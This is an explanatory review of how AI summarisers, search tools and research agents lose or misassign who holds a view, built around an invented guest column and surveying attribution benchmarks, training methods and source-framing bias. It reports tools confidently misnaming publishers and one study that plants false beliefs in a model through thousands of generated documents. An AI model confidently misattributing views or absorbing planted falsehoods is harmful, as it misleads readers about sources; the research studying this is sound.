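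The column and its byline total 85 words, so they fit in one ALCE passage. With the byline included, the passage shows that Keller wrote the column in a personal capacity, so a careful check rejects the sentence about the *Ledger* and accepts the other three. Recall is 3/4, or 75%. Of the five citations, the one to the budget article is irrelevant and the one for the *Ledger* sentence doesn't support it, so precision is 3/5, or 60%.

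Now suppose the software has removed the byline and the guest label but kept the site name, "Morning Ledger". The passage then looks like an article in which the *Ledger* itself predicts higher prices, so the check can reasonably accept all four sentences. That raises recall to 100% and precision to 4/5, or 80%, although the answer is no more accurate than before.

If the chatbot had correctly written "Ana Keller warns", the effect would be the opposite. The check could confirm her name only if the passage included the byline, because the rest of the passage never mentions her. (The chatbot might have found her name in another passage that it didn't cite.) The table shows the expected recall and precision for both versions of the answer.

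| What the check reads | Answer names the *Ledger* | Answer names Keller |
|---|---|---|
| Column, byline and site name | 75%, 60% | 100%, 80% |
| Column and site name | 100%, 80% | 75%, 60% |
| Column only | 75%, 60% | 75%, 60% |

An entailment check can reliably tell the right answer from the wrong one only if the passage says who wrote the column. If the passage gives only the site's name, the wrong answer scores higher. If it names neither the site nor the writer, the check rejects the wrong answer, but it would reject any other name too.

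These scores hold only if the check is careful, and nobody has run it on this column. A lenient model might accept the *Ledger* sentence even with the byline, because the words did appear in the *Ledger*. A model following the browser study's instruction to ignore references to the outlet would probably accept it too.

The byline does less to help a check catch attribution loss, since it doesn't show that the promise to young families is Reeve's.

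### How often the checks are wrong

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests models that check whether evidence supports a claim. It combines seven datasets of human judgments on that question, balanced so that half the claims are supported. A model labels each claim "attributable" or "not attributable", and its score is the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

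GPT-3.5 scored about 80% after extra training on the task. GPT-4, without that training, scored 73% on four of the datasets and 79% on the other three. No model scored above 62% on questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 26% of the claims in that set and wrongly rejected 14%, so its mistakes tended to make answers look better supported than they were.

Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In over 66% of them, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw a necessary inference. In another 26.8%, the human judge had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract. A missing byline creates the same mismatch, because a person looking at the *Ledger*'s website can see that the piece is a guest column.

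Giving the checker the whole page might help with that problem, but could make details easier to overlook. Without extra training, models in the study generally did worse on datasets with longer evidence.

A yes-or-no label doesn't show which part of a sentence lacks support. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) describes a test with a separate category for partial support. This category arguably covers opinions that are reported correctly but attributed to the wrong name. Even the larger models consistently did badly on it. ALCE's precision formula doesn't account for citations that support only part of a sentence.

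Some entailment scores also reward copying. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which one such score consistently rated word-for-word extracts above paraphrased summaries. Three analysts also judged that a simpler measure of similarity in meaning chose better source passages for summary sentences than an entailment model did.

Researchers now use newer models as judges, so the error rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. However, even a better model has no access to bylines that the software has removed.

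### Tests of research agents

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests such agents on 100 PhD-level tasks, and part of the score depends on whether each cited page supports the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On DRACO, a later benchmark with tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

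In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured three properties of a citation separately: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. They tested 14 models with questions from a pool of 130. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The pages these models cited supported the facts less often, from 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

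The claim that the *Ledger* warns about the cap would pass the checks for a working link and a relevant page. Only the factual check could catch the error, and it groups views attributed to the wrong holder with wrong dates and numbers. It also fails a claim when the judge is uncertain, which may help explain why these scores are lower than those from *DeepResearch Bench*.

As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different sources more often when they have more material to combine. The browser summaries that merged two speakers' forecasts made this kind of mistake with a single article. An agent that reads dozens of pages could confuse many more speakers,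 although the study did not test for this error.

*ReportBench* (2025) gives an example of a research report that names the wrong author. OpenAI's Deep Research described a method for training models to query databases and cited a paper that contained it, but credited the work to Kulkarni, who was not one of the paper's authors. Kulkarni had published elsewhere on the same subject, and the ReportBench researchers suspect that the name came from that work in the model's training data. Because the citation and the description were both correct, a check that ignored the name would have passed the sentence.

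A research agent may consist of several models that pass notes to one another, which gives it several chances to lose a name. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find out which model made a mistake. They compare each model's sentences with the material that this model received, instead of comparing only the final report with the original pages. An automated judge, GPT-5 mini, then assigns each faulty sentence to one of four types:

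- hallucination, where the input does not fully support the sentence
- reliance on input that had no citation
- a supported sentence with no citation of its own
- a sentence that cites too few of the sources it used

None of these is specific to views attributed to the wrong holder. If a model changes "Keller warns" to "the *Ledger* warns", the judge should label the change a hallucination. If the model drops "Reeve said", the judge may find no mistake, since the input contains the claim.

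Hirsch and colleagues' method could still show where a system loses the holder of a view. Suppose one model reads web pages and records that "the *Ledger* warns" of something, and a second model copies this into the report. The method would trace the error to the first model, because the second reproduced its input accurately. A developer would then know to change how the system handles bylines, not how it writes reports.

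Models that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than most others. In a system called MS-Agent, the judge found mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences these models wrote. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where a model summarised all the results of a search together, it found mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents summarised at once may not explain the whole gap.

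The model that assembles AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the model to avoid uncited information and giving it original extracts instead of another model's notes raised citation recall by 5%.

Hirsch and colleagues have a separate label for extracts that lose necessary context when copied from a page, which could apply to Reeve's promise copied without his name. The judge gave this label to 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's. However, it checks whether the whole page supports the extract, so it may miss a promise that the page only quotes.

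On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automated labels matched the human ones 76% of the time, and agreement was 0.62 after correcting for chance. Two people labelling independently had reached 0.71, so the task is difficult for people too. Like these tests, the legal benchmark LePhantomCite has no separate category for views attributed to the wrong holder.

### Which publisher issued the text?

The best-known test of whether AI tools can identify publishers is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study from Columbia University's Tow Center published by CJR in March 2025. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each query asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

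The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine. They checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. They labeled answers as correct, correct but incomplete, partly incorrect or completely incorrect. Two further labels covered cases where the tool gave no information and cases where the publisher had blocked the tool's crawler, the program it uses to collect web pages.

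Overall, the tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% incorrect, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but included hedging language in only 15 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered.

Some tools cited a republished copy of an article instead of the original. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, whose publisher had blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Republishing complicates the question of who published a text, since Yahoo did publish the page that ChatGPT cited but wasn't the original publisher.

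The researchers tried each excerpt only once per tool and acknowledged that people rarely use chatbots this way. The tests took place in February 2025, and the tools have changed since then. Newer chatbots did much better on factual questions about BBC stories, but those questions didn't involve tracing an excerpt.

The Tow Center's queries asked tools to identify an excerpt's publisher, so "the *Morning Ledger*" would have been the right answer for an excerpt from Keller's column. None of the queries asked whose opinion an excerpt expressed, so the test doesn't show how often tools credit a newspaper with a contributor's view. It does show how a tool could make a worse error, by naming the wrong publisher and then crediting Keller's opinion to a newspaper that never printed it.

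### Who is speaking?

Quotation benchmarks come closest to testing whether a model can identify who holds a view. One of the main collections, PolNeAR, contains news articles about the 2016 US presidential candidates. Annotators marked the source, cue and content of each attribution, as Pareti's annotators did. *CofeNet* (2022) describes an earlier program for extracting these parts and explains that each word can have only one label.

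Allowing only one label per word is a problem when one report contains another. In "Reeve added that the central bank expects rents to hold steady", the words "the central bank" are part of what Reeve said and also name the source of the forecast. A single label can't record both, so a program could get every label right without showing that it can follow a chain of speakers. The labels also don't distinguish a person from an organisation.

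Recent tests of language models cover parts of this task, and none of those described here gives a score for the cue. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to find every statement that journalists had attributed to a source in 34 news articles (557 statements in total). For each statement, the models also had to give the source's name, type and title, and the reason the article included that source.

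This test does separate organisations from people. Its five source types are named people, named organisations, documents, anonymous sources and unnamed groups. Vincent and colleagues conclude that the models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, still needed to get better at finding all the statements and identifying the source types. The models had even more trouble with the reasons for including a source.

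The types don't record whether a person is speaking for their employer, so a press officer and an employee with a private opinion both count as named people. The title field might list the press officer as a spokesperson, but the model doesn't have to decide whether the statement is the employer's position. The dataset behind *Multi-Layer Ranking with Large Language Models for News Source Recommendation* (2024), a system for suggesting experts to journalists, accepts both people and organisations as speakers, but it doesn't require a model to choose between a person and their employer either.

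The highest recent score comes from novels. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a small specialised model that matched 94.5% of quotations to the right character and ran more than 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language models. But news relies much more on paraphrase, and in the test portion of the *Multi-Layer Ranking* dataset, 79% of the quotes had no quotation marks.

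*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could name who wrote each quote. When asked directly and given no other information, the best models were right about 25% to 27% of the time on one of the two sets of quotes, and less often on the other. These figures measure what the models remember, which matters little when a model is summarising an article it has been given.

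In a more relevant part of the experiment, the researchers gave the models five quotes with their authors' names and asked for a brief summary of the context in which one of the quotes was written. They did not ask who wrote it. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in about 4% to 12% of cases, depending on the group of authors. Llama 4 Maverick failed in 15% to 32%, and GLM-5 in less than 2%.

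The prompt included the right name, so these failures can't come from not knowing the author. This is some of the best evidence that models can drop the name of whoever holds a view while writing, a possibility that the study of newsroom tools did not rule out. However, the researchers told the models to answer in one sentence, which makes a name easier to leave out. Leaving an author out of a summary of a quote's context also does less harm than leaving the speaker out of a disputed claim about house prices.

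When the models had only the quote, they left white women and Black men uncredited about 10 percentage points more often than white men, and Black women about 15 points more often. The researchers had matched the quoted authors by how many search results their names produced, so fame is unlikely to explain the whole difference. All the authors were individuals, so the test can't show whether models treat institutions differently.

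### An illustrative test

This design is an illustration and has not been run. It keeps the sentence "The cap will push house prices up" the same and changes only the speaker's role. Every version appears in the *Morning Ledger* and mentions both Keller and Northgate Bank, so a model can't answer correctly just by picking the only name in the text.

| Version | What surrounds the sentence | Who holds the view | Error to count |
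|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | A news report says that Keller is speaking for Northgate Bank. | Northgate Bank | Presenting it as Keller's private opinion |
| Employee writing privately | A news report quotes Keller's personal blog and gives her employer's name. | Keller | Crediting the bank |
| Guest contributor | The page has a guest label, Keller's byline and her disclaimer. | Keller | Crediting the *Ledger* |
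| Quoted opponent | An unsigned editorial quotes Keller, notes that she speaks for herself, and says she is wrong. | Keller | Crediting the *Ledger*, which rejects the view |

The model would first summarise the page without being told that the test is about attribution. In a separate chat, it would answer "Whose view is it that the cap will push house prices up?" If it names Keller in that answer but not in the summary, it dropped her name while writing. If it gets both wrong, it probably misread the page.

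People would compare the holder the model names with the one in the table. They wouldn't need an entailment check, because whoever wrote the pages already knows the answer. They would mark a missing holder separately from a wrong one and accept "Keller, speaking for Northgate Bank" in the spokesperson version.

The four results should stay separate, because a model that always credited Keller would average 75%, which looks respectable, without understanding her role. It would be wrong only in the spokesperson version, which is the only one that a model that always credited the bank would get right.

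The researchers would need many sets of four pages, with different subjects, names and sentences. Using invented organisations would keep training data about a real bank's position from influencing the models' answers. To distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, a test would need about 435 independent answers for each version, given the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference.

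Running the guest-column version again without its label and byline would show how much the model depends on them. The correct response would then be that the page doesn't identify the author. If the model named the *Ledger* much more often without them than with them, an obvious fix would be to restore them to the passage. If it named the *Ledger* about equally often, the fault would lie in how the model reads or writes.

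## Training and prompting methods that keep speaker and stance

Meeting transcripts label each remark with its speaker, so a tester can look up a remark to check whether a summary credits it to the right person. This makes meetings and chats convenient for counting speaker errors and testing ways to reduce them. The results are less informative about institutions because the speakers are nearly always individuals.

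### Speaker errors in meetings and chats

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on questions about 20 transcripts of product design meetings, academic research meetings and parliamentary sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and graded the answers. After each round, it concentrated on the kinds of question the models had handled worst. An answer failed if it scored 3 or lower out of 5 for either faithfulness to the transcript or completeness. A model then sorted the failures into eight categories, including naming the wrong speaker.

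| Model | Answers that failed | Failures with the wrong speaker | All answers with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 10.7% | About 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 13.5% | About 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 19.5% | About 3.0% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Even the weakest model named the wrong speaker in only about one answer in 33, although the questions were unusually hard. On five of the transcripts, the adaptive search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random. The true rates on these questions could be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the grader caught only 81% of failures in a validation test.

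More speakers did not necessarily mean more failures. GPT-5.2-chat failed least often on parliamentary sessions, which had up to 105 speakers, and most often on design meetings, which had four. Members of parliament mostly speak in turn, while participants in design meetings jump between subjects.

Summarising gives a model more chances to omit the speaker, because nobody has asked who said what. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and human annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. In 20.8% of the summaries, the annotators found a speaker's statement presented as fact. The team calls this "viewpoint distortion", which is the same as attribution loss.

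In one of the team's examples, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe. A summary that the assistant "began looking up a recipe" treats that claim as fact, when the transcript shows only that the assistant said so. This error was most common at the start of a summary. People often begin by explaining why they want something, and the model repeated their explanations as facts.

Swapping the two speakers was probably less common than stating their words as fact. The annotators found swapped speakers or turns in the wrong order in 24% of the summaries, so at most 24% had swapped speakers.

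Ramnath and colleagues also tested whether newer models could find these errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%. For swapped speakers, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%. For attribution loss, where a summary presents a claim as fact, GPT-5 scored 78%, but Claude scored 57%, only slightly above chance.

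### ConFiT and the swapped names

One early method for reducing speaker errors trains a model on deliberately false summaries. Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *CONFIT*, started by examining how the summarisers of the time went wrong. They checked four models' summaries of 19 chats and defined eight types of error:

- missing information
- redundant information
- wrong circumstances, such as a date or place
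- wrong reference, such as "Darlene asked Mohit" for "Mohit asked Darlene"
- wrong negation
- wrong object
- wrong tense
- wrong modality, such as "School is cancelled" for "School may be cancelled"

Missing information and wrong references together made up about 45% of the errors.

The team then generated false summaries to train against. A program swapped nouns at random in a correct summary, so that "Reeve expects prices to fall, and Keller expects them to rise" could become "Keller expects prices to fall, and Reeve expects them to rise". It could also produce nonsense such as "Prices expect Reeve to fall", which teaches a model less because it is easy to reject. The team made other false summaries by swapping verbs, or by having a model summarise a chat with its numbers hidden, 30% of its sentences deleted or its references to people altered.

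Training a model means adjusting it to lower a score called the loss. ConFiT's loss has three parts:

J = L + αL_con + βL_self

L is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the correct summary. The weights α and β set how much the other two parts count. L_con is the contrastive loss, which separates correct summaries from false ones:

L_con = −Σ log [exp(cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(cᵢ, cₖ))]

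Each c is a vector, a list of numbers the model uses to represent one summary. Here cᵢ and cⱼ represent two correct versions, which the team produced by translating a summary into another language and back, and each cₖ represents a false summary. The cosine, cos, measures how similar two vectors are and is 1 when they point the same way.

With one pair of correct summaries and one false summary, the formula reduces to cos(cᵢ, cₖ) − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ). Suppose a correct summary initially has a similarity of 0.9 to both its paraphrase and a false version that swaps Reeve and Keller, so the loss is 0. If training lowers the similarity to the false version to 0.1 and leaves the other at 0.9, the loss falls to −0.8. The model has learned to represent the swap as a change in meaning, even though nearly all the words are the same.

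L_self trains the model to keep track of speakers by having it predict whether two words or utterances from the chat come from the same person. This is meant to help with "I" and "we", which refer to different people whenever the speaker changes.

The team applied ConFiT to three models: BART, Pegasus and T5. Annotators, most of them members of the team, checked summaries of 100 chats and 20 meetings without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of summaries with each error before and after ConFiT.

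| Error | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference, chats | 37% → 17% | 25% → 18% | 46% → 13% |
| Wrong reference, meetings | 35% → 30% | 35% → 30% | 50% → 50% |
| Wrong negation, chats | 4% → 1% | 7% → 2% | 1% → 1% |
| Wrong modality, chats | 6% → 1% | 3% → 5% | 5% → 8% |

ConFiT clearly reduced wrong references in chat summaries for BART and T5, but the drop for Pegasus could be due to chance. It did little for meetings, where a single summary accounts for a five-point change. Tang and colleagues think most of the reduction in wrong references came from L_self, not from the contrastive loss, which uses swapped names.

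The last row matters for stance because turning "may" into "will" makes a speaker sound more certain than they were. ConFiT did not consistently reduce this error.

Training of this kind can also leave models dropping attributions. In one of the chats, Amanda says she can't find Betty's phone number, and the human-written summary used as the correct answer reads "Amanda doesn't have it". Leaving out the attribution is fine in a chat between friends, but a model trained on thousands of such summaries learns to state what speakers say as fact. ConFiT penalises a model for crediting Amanda's words to Hannah, but not for leaving out "Amanda says".

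All the speakers in these tests were people. A developer could adapt the method to institutions by writing correct summaries that name Ana Keller and false ones that replace her with the *Morning Ledger* or Northgate Bank. ConFiT's results for chats don't show how well this would work.

### What came after ConFiT

General-purpose models can now summarise a meeting without special training. In a 2025 competition for automatic minutes, the organisers' baseline was GPT-4, told in one sentence to summarise the meeting in five to ten bullet points. Researchers who still train summarisers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes summaries, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

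*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes how one team in that competition used this method on BART. The team scored each summary by comparing its named entities, such as people and organisations, with those in the source. This should discourage invented names. But a score that only compared lists of names would miss the swap that ConFiT trained against, because "Darlene asked Mohit" contains the same names as "Mohit asked Darlene".

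Ramnath and colleagues report that other researchers train with a score from a language model that checks for particular errors. The checker could also look for lost attributions, but training would depend on its accuracy, and a checker with 57% balanced accuracy would often reward the wrong summary.

### Tying a fact to its document

A chatbot that answers from memory has no fetched page to cite. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to identify which document it had learned a fact from.

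Researchers generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as where they worked or studied, and had an identifier made from the first three letters of their surnames. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

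When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model answered many questions correctly but rarely cited the right document. When it followed every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The researchers suspect that a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole rather than to the individual facts in it.

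Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Putting the identifier at the end of the document and training the model to recite the rest of the document first also worked and did less damage, but it made answers longer. The model also had to see each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

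Later work improved on these results. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) turned citing into explicit training tasks and raised citation precision and recall by up to 32 percentage points compared with passive methods. *The SMeL Test* (2025) still describes models trained with web addresses or document identifiers as "small proofs of concept".

Khalifa and colleagues tested documents as sources, not people or organisations as holders of views. An identifier for the *Ledger*'s guest column would apply equally to Jonas Reeve's promise and to Keller's rejection of it, so a model could cite the column correctly and still state the promise as fact.

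However, the finding about position may be relevant to holders. A newspaper usually prints a byline once, at the top of the page, where the identifier did badly. If bylines work the same way, a model may learn Keller's argument but not that it was hers. Putting the holder's name after every claim in the training text might help, but that extrapolates from one small model and invented biographies.

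### Learning which sources to believe

Training can also affect how much a model relies on a source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this in two stages.

In the first stage, they replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did (she was a queen), and on definitions that linked each alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two random strings of letters, each representing a source. Definitions from one source always fitted the answers, while those from the other never did.

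In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions or answers to check them against. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions with the reliable string more than the others. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

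A source's good record also made the model rely on that source's mistakes. When the researchers made the reliable string correct only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string's false definitions than on true definitions from the unreliable source, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

One result doesn't fit this account, and the researchers could not explain it. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on definitions with the reliable string.

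Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents that named people and institutions, a more realistic setting than random strings. They wanted to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. The trained model kept asserting most of the less outlandish claims even after a warning that its training had included something false.

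The team then compared documents that named well-known, credible people and institutions, documents that named believable invented ones, and documents that named none. Whom the documents named didn't affect how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language had a larger effect, but also made the documents more generic.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the strings predicted which definitions were true, so they were useful to the model. In the documents that Slocum and colleagues used, every source supported the same claim, so the names didn't help the model predict anything. Neither experiment reproduces the mixed record of a real newspaper or ministry.

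Even when the training documents credited a claim to a named institution, the model came to assert it in its own voice. The model lost the attribution during training, before anyone asked it for a summary.

Slocum and colleagues did not vary whether the documents doubted or denied the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested denial in a side experiment, where they trained a model on definitions that used "is" or "is not" in place of the random strings. The model had learned more from the "is" statements, as it should, when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. It therefore seems to have treated the denials only partly as denials. The experiment used statements about people and did not involve institutions.

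Some researchers train models to drop attribution on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training meant to make a model treat facts in its instructions as its own knowledge, so an answer that credits them to the instructions counts as a failure. The training worked better than stating the facts in the prompt, but the model often backed down when someone argued with it. A developer could instead reward answers that credit the source, though these results don't show whether that would be easier.

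### Naming a source in the prompt

Adding a source's name to a question takes much less work than retraining a model. *According to* (2023) tested this method by asking ChatGPT to base its answers on Wikipedia. The best wording was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia".

The researchers measured how much of each answer overlapped with Wikipedia. Compared with adding no instruction, prompts of this type increased the overlap or left it unchanged, while prompts discouraging the use of Wikipedia lowered it or left it unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, by up to 6% on one set of factual questions and 2.5% on another.

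*Verifiable by Design* (2024) trains a model to quote from a chosen collection of text without being instructed to. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program ranks them by how much of their wording appears in that collection. Training then favours the higher-ranked answer in pairs of similar length, so that the model isn't rewarded just for writing more.

Both methods treat a collection of documents as the source and reward a model for repeating its wording. If the collection were the *Ledger*'s archive, "Young families will be able to buy again" would score very well because it repeats the wording of Keller's column exactly, and including or omitting Reeve's name would not change the score.

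Naming a publisher in the prompt may even encourage misattribution, as similar instructions in the broadcasters' audit may have done with Gemini. "According to Wikipedia" is usually harmless because an encyclopedia rarely has opinions of its own, but "according to the *Morning Ledger*" is misleading when the view belongs to a guest contributor.

A better instruction would ask directly who holds each view, for example: "For every opinion or forecast, name the person or body that holds it, and do not credit a publisher with a view it only reports." This is a proposal, and the nearest measured gain comes from Nguyen and Salim, who told models not to check facts but tested only users' beliefs, not the views of organisations. They also point out that a chatbot should both acknowledge a false belief and correct it, and that these aims can conflict. A summariser has the same problem when a minister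 says something false, because it should report the statement without appearing to agree with it.

### Keeping the byline with every passage

No instruction can help a model name Keller if the system has already removed her name. A search tool that splits pages into passages could attach a short header to each one:

> Publisher: *Morning Ledger*. Type: guest column. Author: Ana Keller, economist at Northgate Bank, writing in a personal capacity.

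A model that receives only "I expect them to rise" can use this header to identify the speaker. A later citation check can also use it to confirm Keller's name.

If the passage begins with "Young families will be able to buy again", the header names Keller, which makes the model more likely to credit Reeve's promise to her. To prevent this, the system would also need to carry over the last speaker, with a line such as "The previous sentence reports Jonas Reeve." Repeating the last sentence or two of each passage at the start of the next might achieve the same thing more simply.

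The method also depends on publishers labelling their pages consistently. If a page marks a guest column only with a small picture of its author, the software has little to copy into the header. The header should then read "Author: unknown", because the model is more likely to fill in the site's name if the field is empty.

This is also a proposal. The tests with swapped German party names, which did use organisations as the holders of views, suggest that a correct label would help and a wrong one would do harm.

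### Extracting holder, cue and content before writing

Another approach splits summarising into two steps. The model first fills in a record for each claim and then writes the summary from the records. The instruction for the first step might be: "For each claim, give the holder, the words that show this, the content, and the author's stance. If the text does not show who holds it, write 'unknown'." Applied by hand to Keller's column, this produces:

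| Sentence | Holder | Cue | Content | Keller's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jonas Reeve | "said" | The cap will bring house prices down within a year. | Rejects |
| 2 | Jonas Reeve | None; continues sentence 1 | Young families will be able to buy again. | Rejects |
| 3 | Ana Keller | None; byline | Reeve's promises are wishful thinking. | Asserts |
| 4 | Ana Keller | None; byline | Builders are cutting their plans, so prices will rise. | Asserts |
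| 5 | The central bank, according to Reeve | "added", "expects" | Rents will hold steady. | Rejects |
| 6 | Ana Keller | "I expect" | Rents will rise. | Asserts |

A separate record for the page would give the publisher, the guest label and Keller's capacity. It would also list the *Ledger*'s own stance as "none stated", which should make the model less likely to invent one.

The second step could then produce this summary:

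> In a guest column for the *Morning Ledger*, the economist Ana Keller dismisses finance minister Jonas Reeve's claim that his mortgage cap will lower house prices within a year and let young families buy again. She argues that prices will rise because builders are cutting their plans. Reeve says the central bank expects rents to hold steady, but Keller expects them to rise.

The summary attributes every view to its holder, but it is 63 words long, and the column is only 85 words with its byline. A user who wants one sentence could get "In a guest column, the economist Ana Keller argues that Jonas Reeve's mortgage cap will raise house prices, not lower them as he promises." That sentence is 24 words long, while "The mortgage cap will raise house prices" is only seven. Any method that preserves attribution has to keep the model from dropping it to save words.

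For each claim in the summary, a program could look up the holder in the records and test whether the summary names them. This would flag the seven-word version, which an entailment check might pass. The test is useful only if the records are right. If a model assigns sentence 2 to Keller in the first step, the second step will confirm the mistake.

Sentence 2, which has no cue, and sentence 5, which contains a report within a report, would be the hardest to record correctly. A form with room for only one name would leave out either Reeve or the central bank. The form also needs to allow "unknown" for passages that begin partway through someone's speech.

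The worked example shows what correct records would look like but doesn't measure how often a model would produce them. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) reports an error rate for a related method, CASPER, which summarises interrogations one attribute at a time, such as the details of the event. Annotated errors of five kinds appeared in 18% of its summaries, the lowest rate among the six methods compared, which included GPT-4o. Many of the others left out critical information.

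This supports the idea that a model omits less when it has a form to fill in. But CASPER's attributes describe what happened, not who holds a view, and its speakers are individuals giving testimony. A test with organisations would need pages where a bank, its economist and a newspaper could each plausibly hold the view.

### When a name changes the judgement

A drawback of keeping the holder's name in a model's input is that the name can affect how the model treats the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral.

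Four models each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. The prompt either named no source or attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. The attributions were often false, since a model had written every statement. Because the same statements were rated in every condition, any difference between conditions came from the label.

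When no source was given, the models' agreement with the statements averaged over 90%, whichever model had written them. Most source labels changed agreement very little. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 percentage points and Deepseek's by 0.53, and raised o3-mini's by 0.6.

The label "a person from China" had a much larger effect. Across all topics, it lowered Deepseek's agreement by 6.18 points compared with naming no source. The table shows the change for Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza.

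| Model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Adding the author's country could completely change individual ratings. Deepseek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

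Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assumed people agree with their country's government and marked down statements that didn't fit, rather than simply being hostile to Chinese people. The results for Gaza partly support this, because the Chinese label slightly raised agreement for Deepseek and Mistral on that topic. The models seem to have judged statements partly by whether the person would say them instead of whether they were right.

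The study used only people and language models as sources, not organisations. If organisations have the same effect, labels will be riskiest when they make a view look out of character. People expect a bank's economist to oppose a cap on lending, so if she supports one, a model might weaken her argument or credit it to somebody else in the article.

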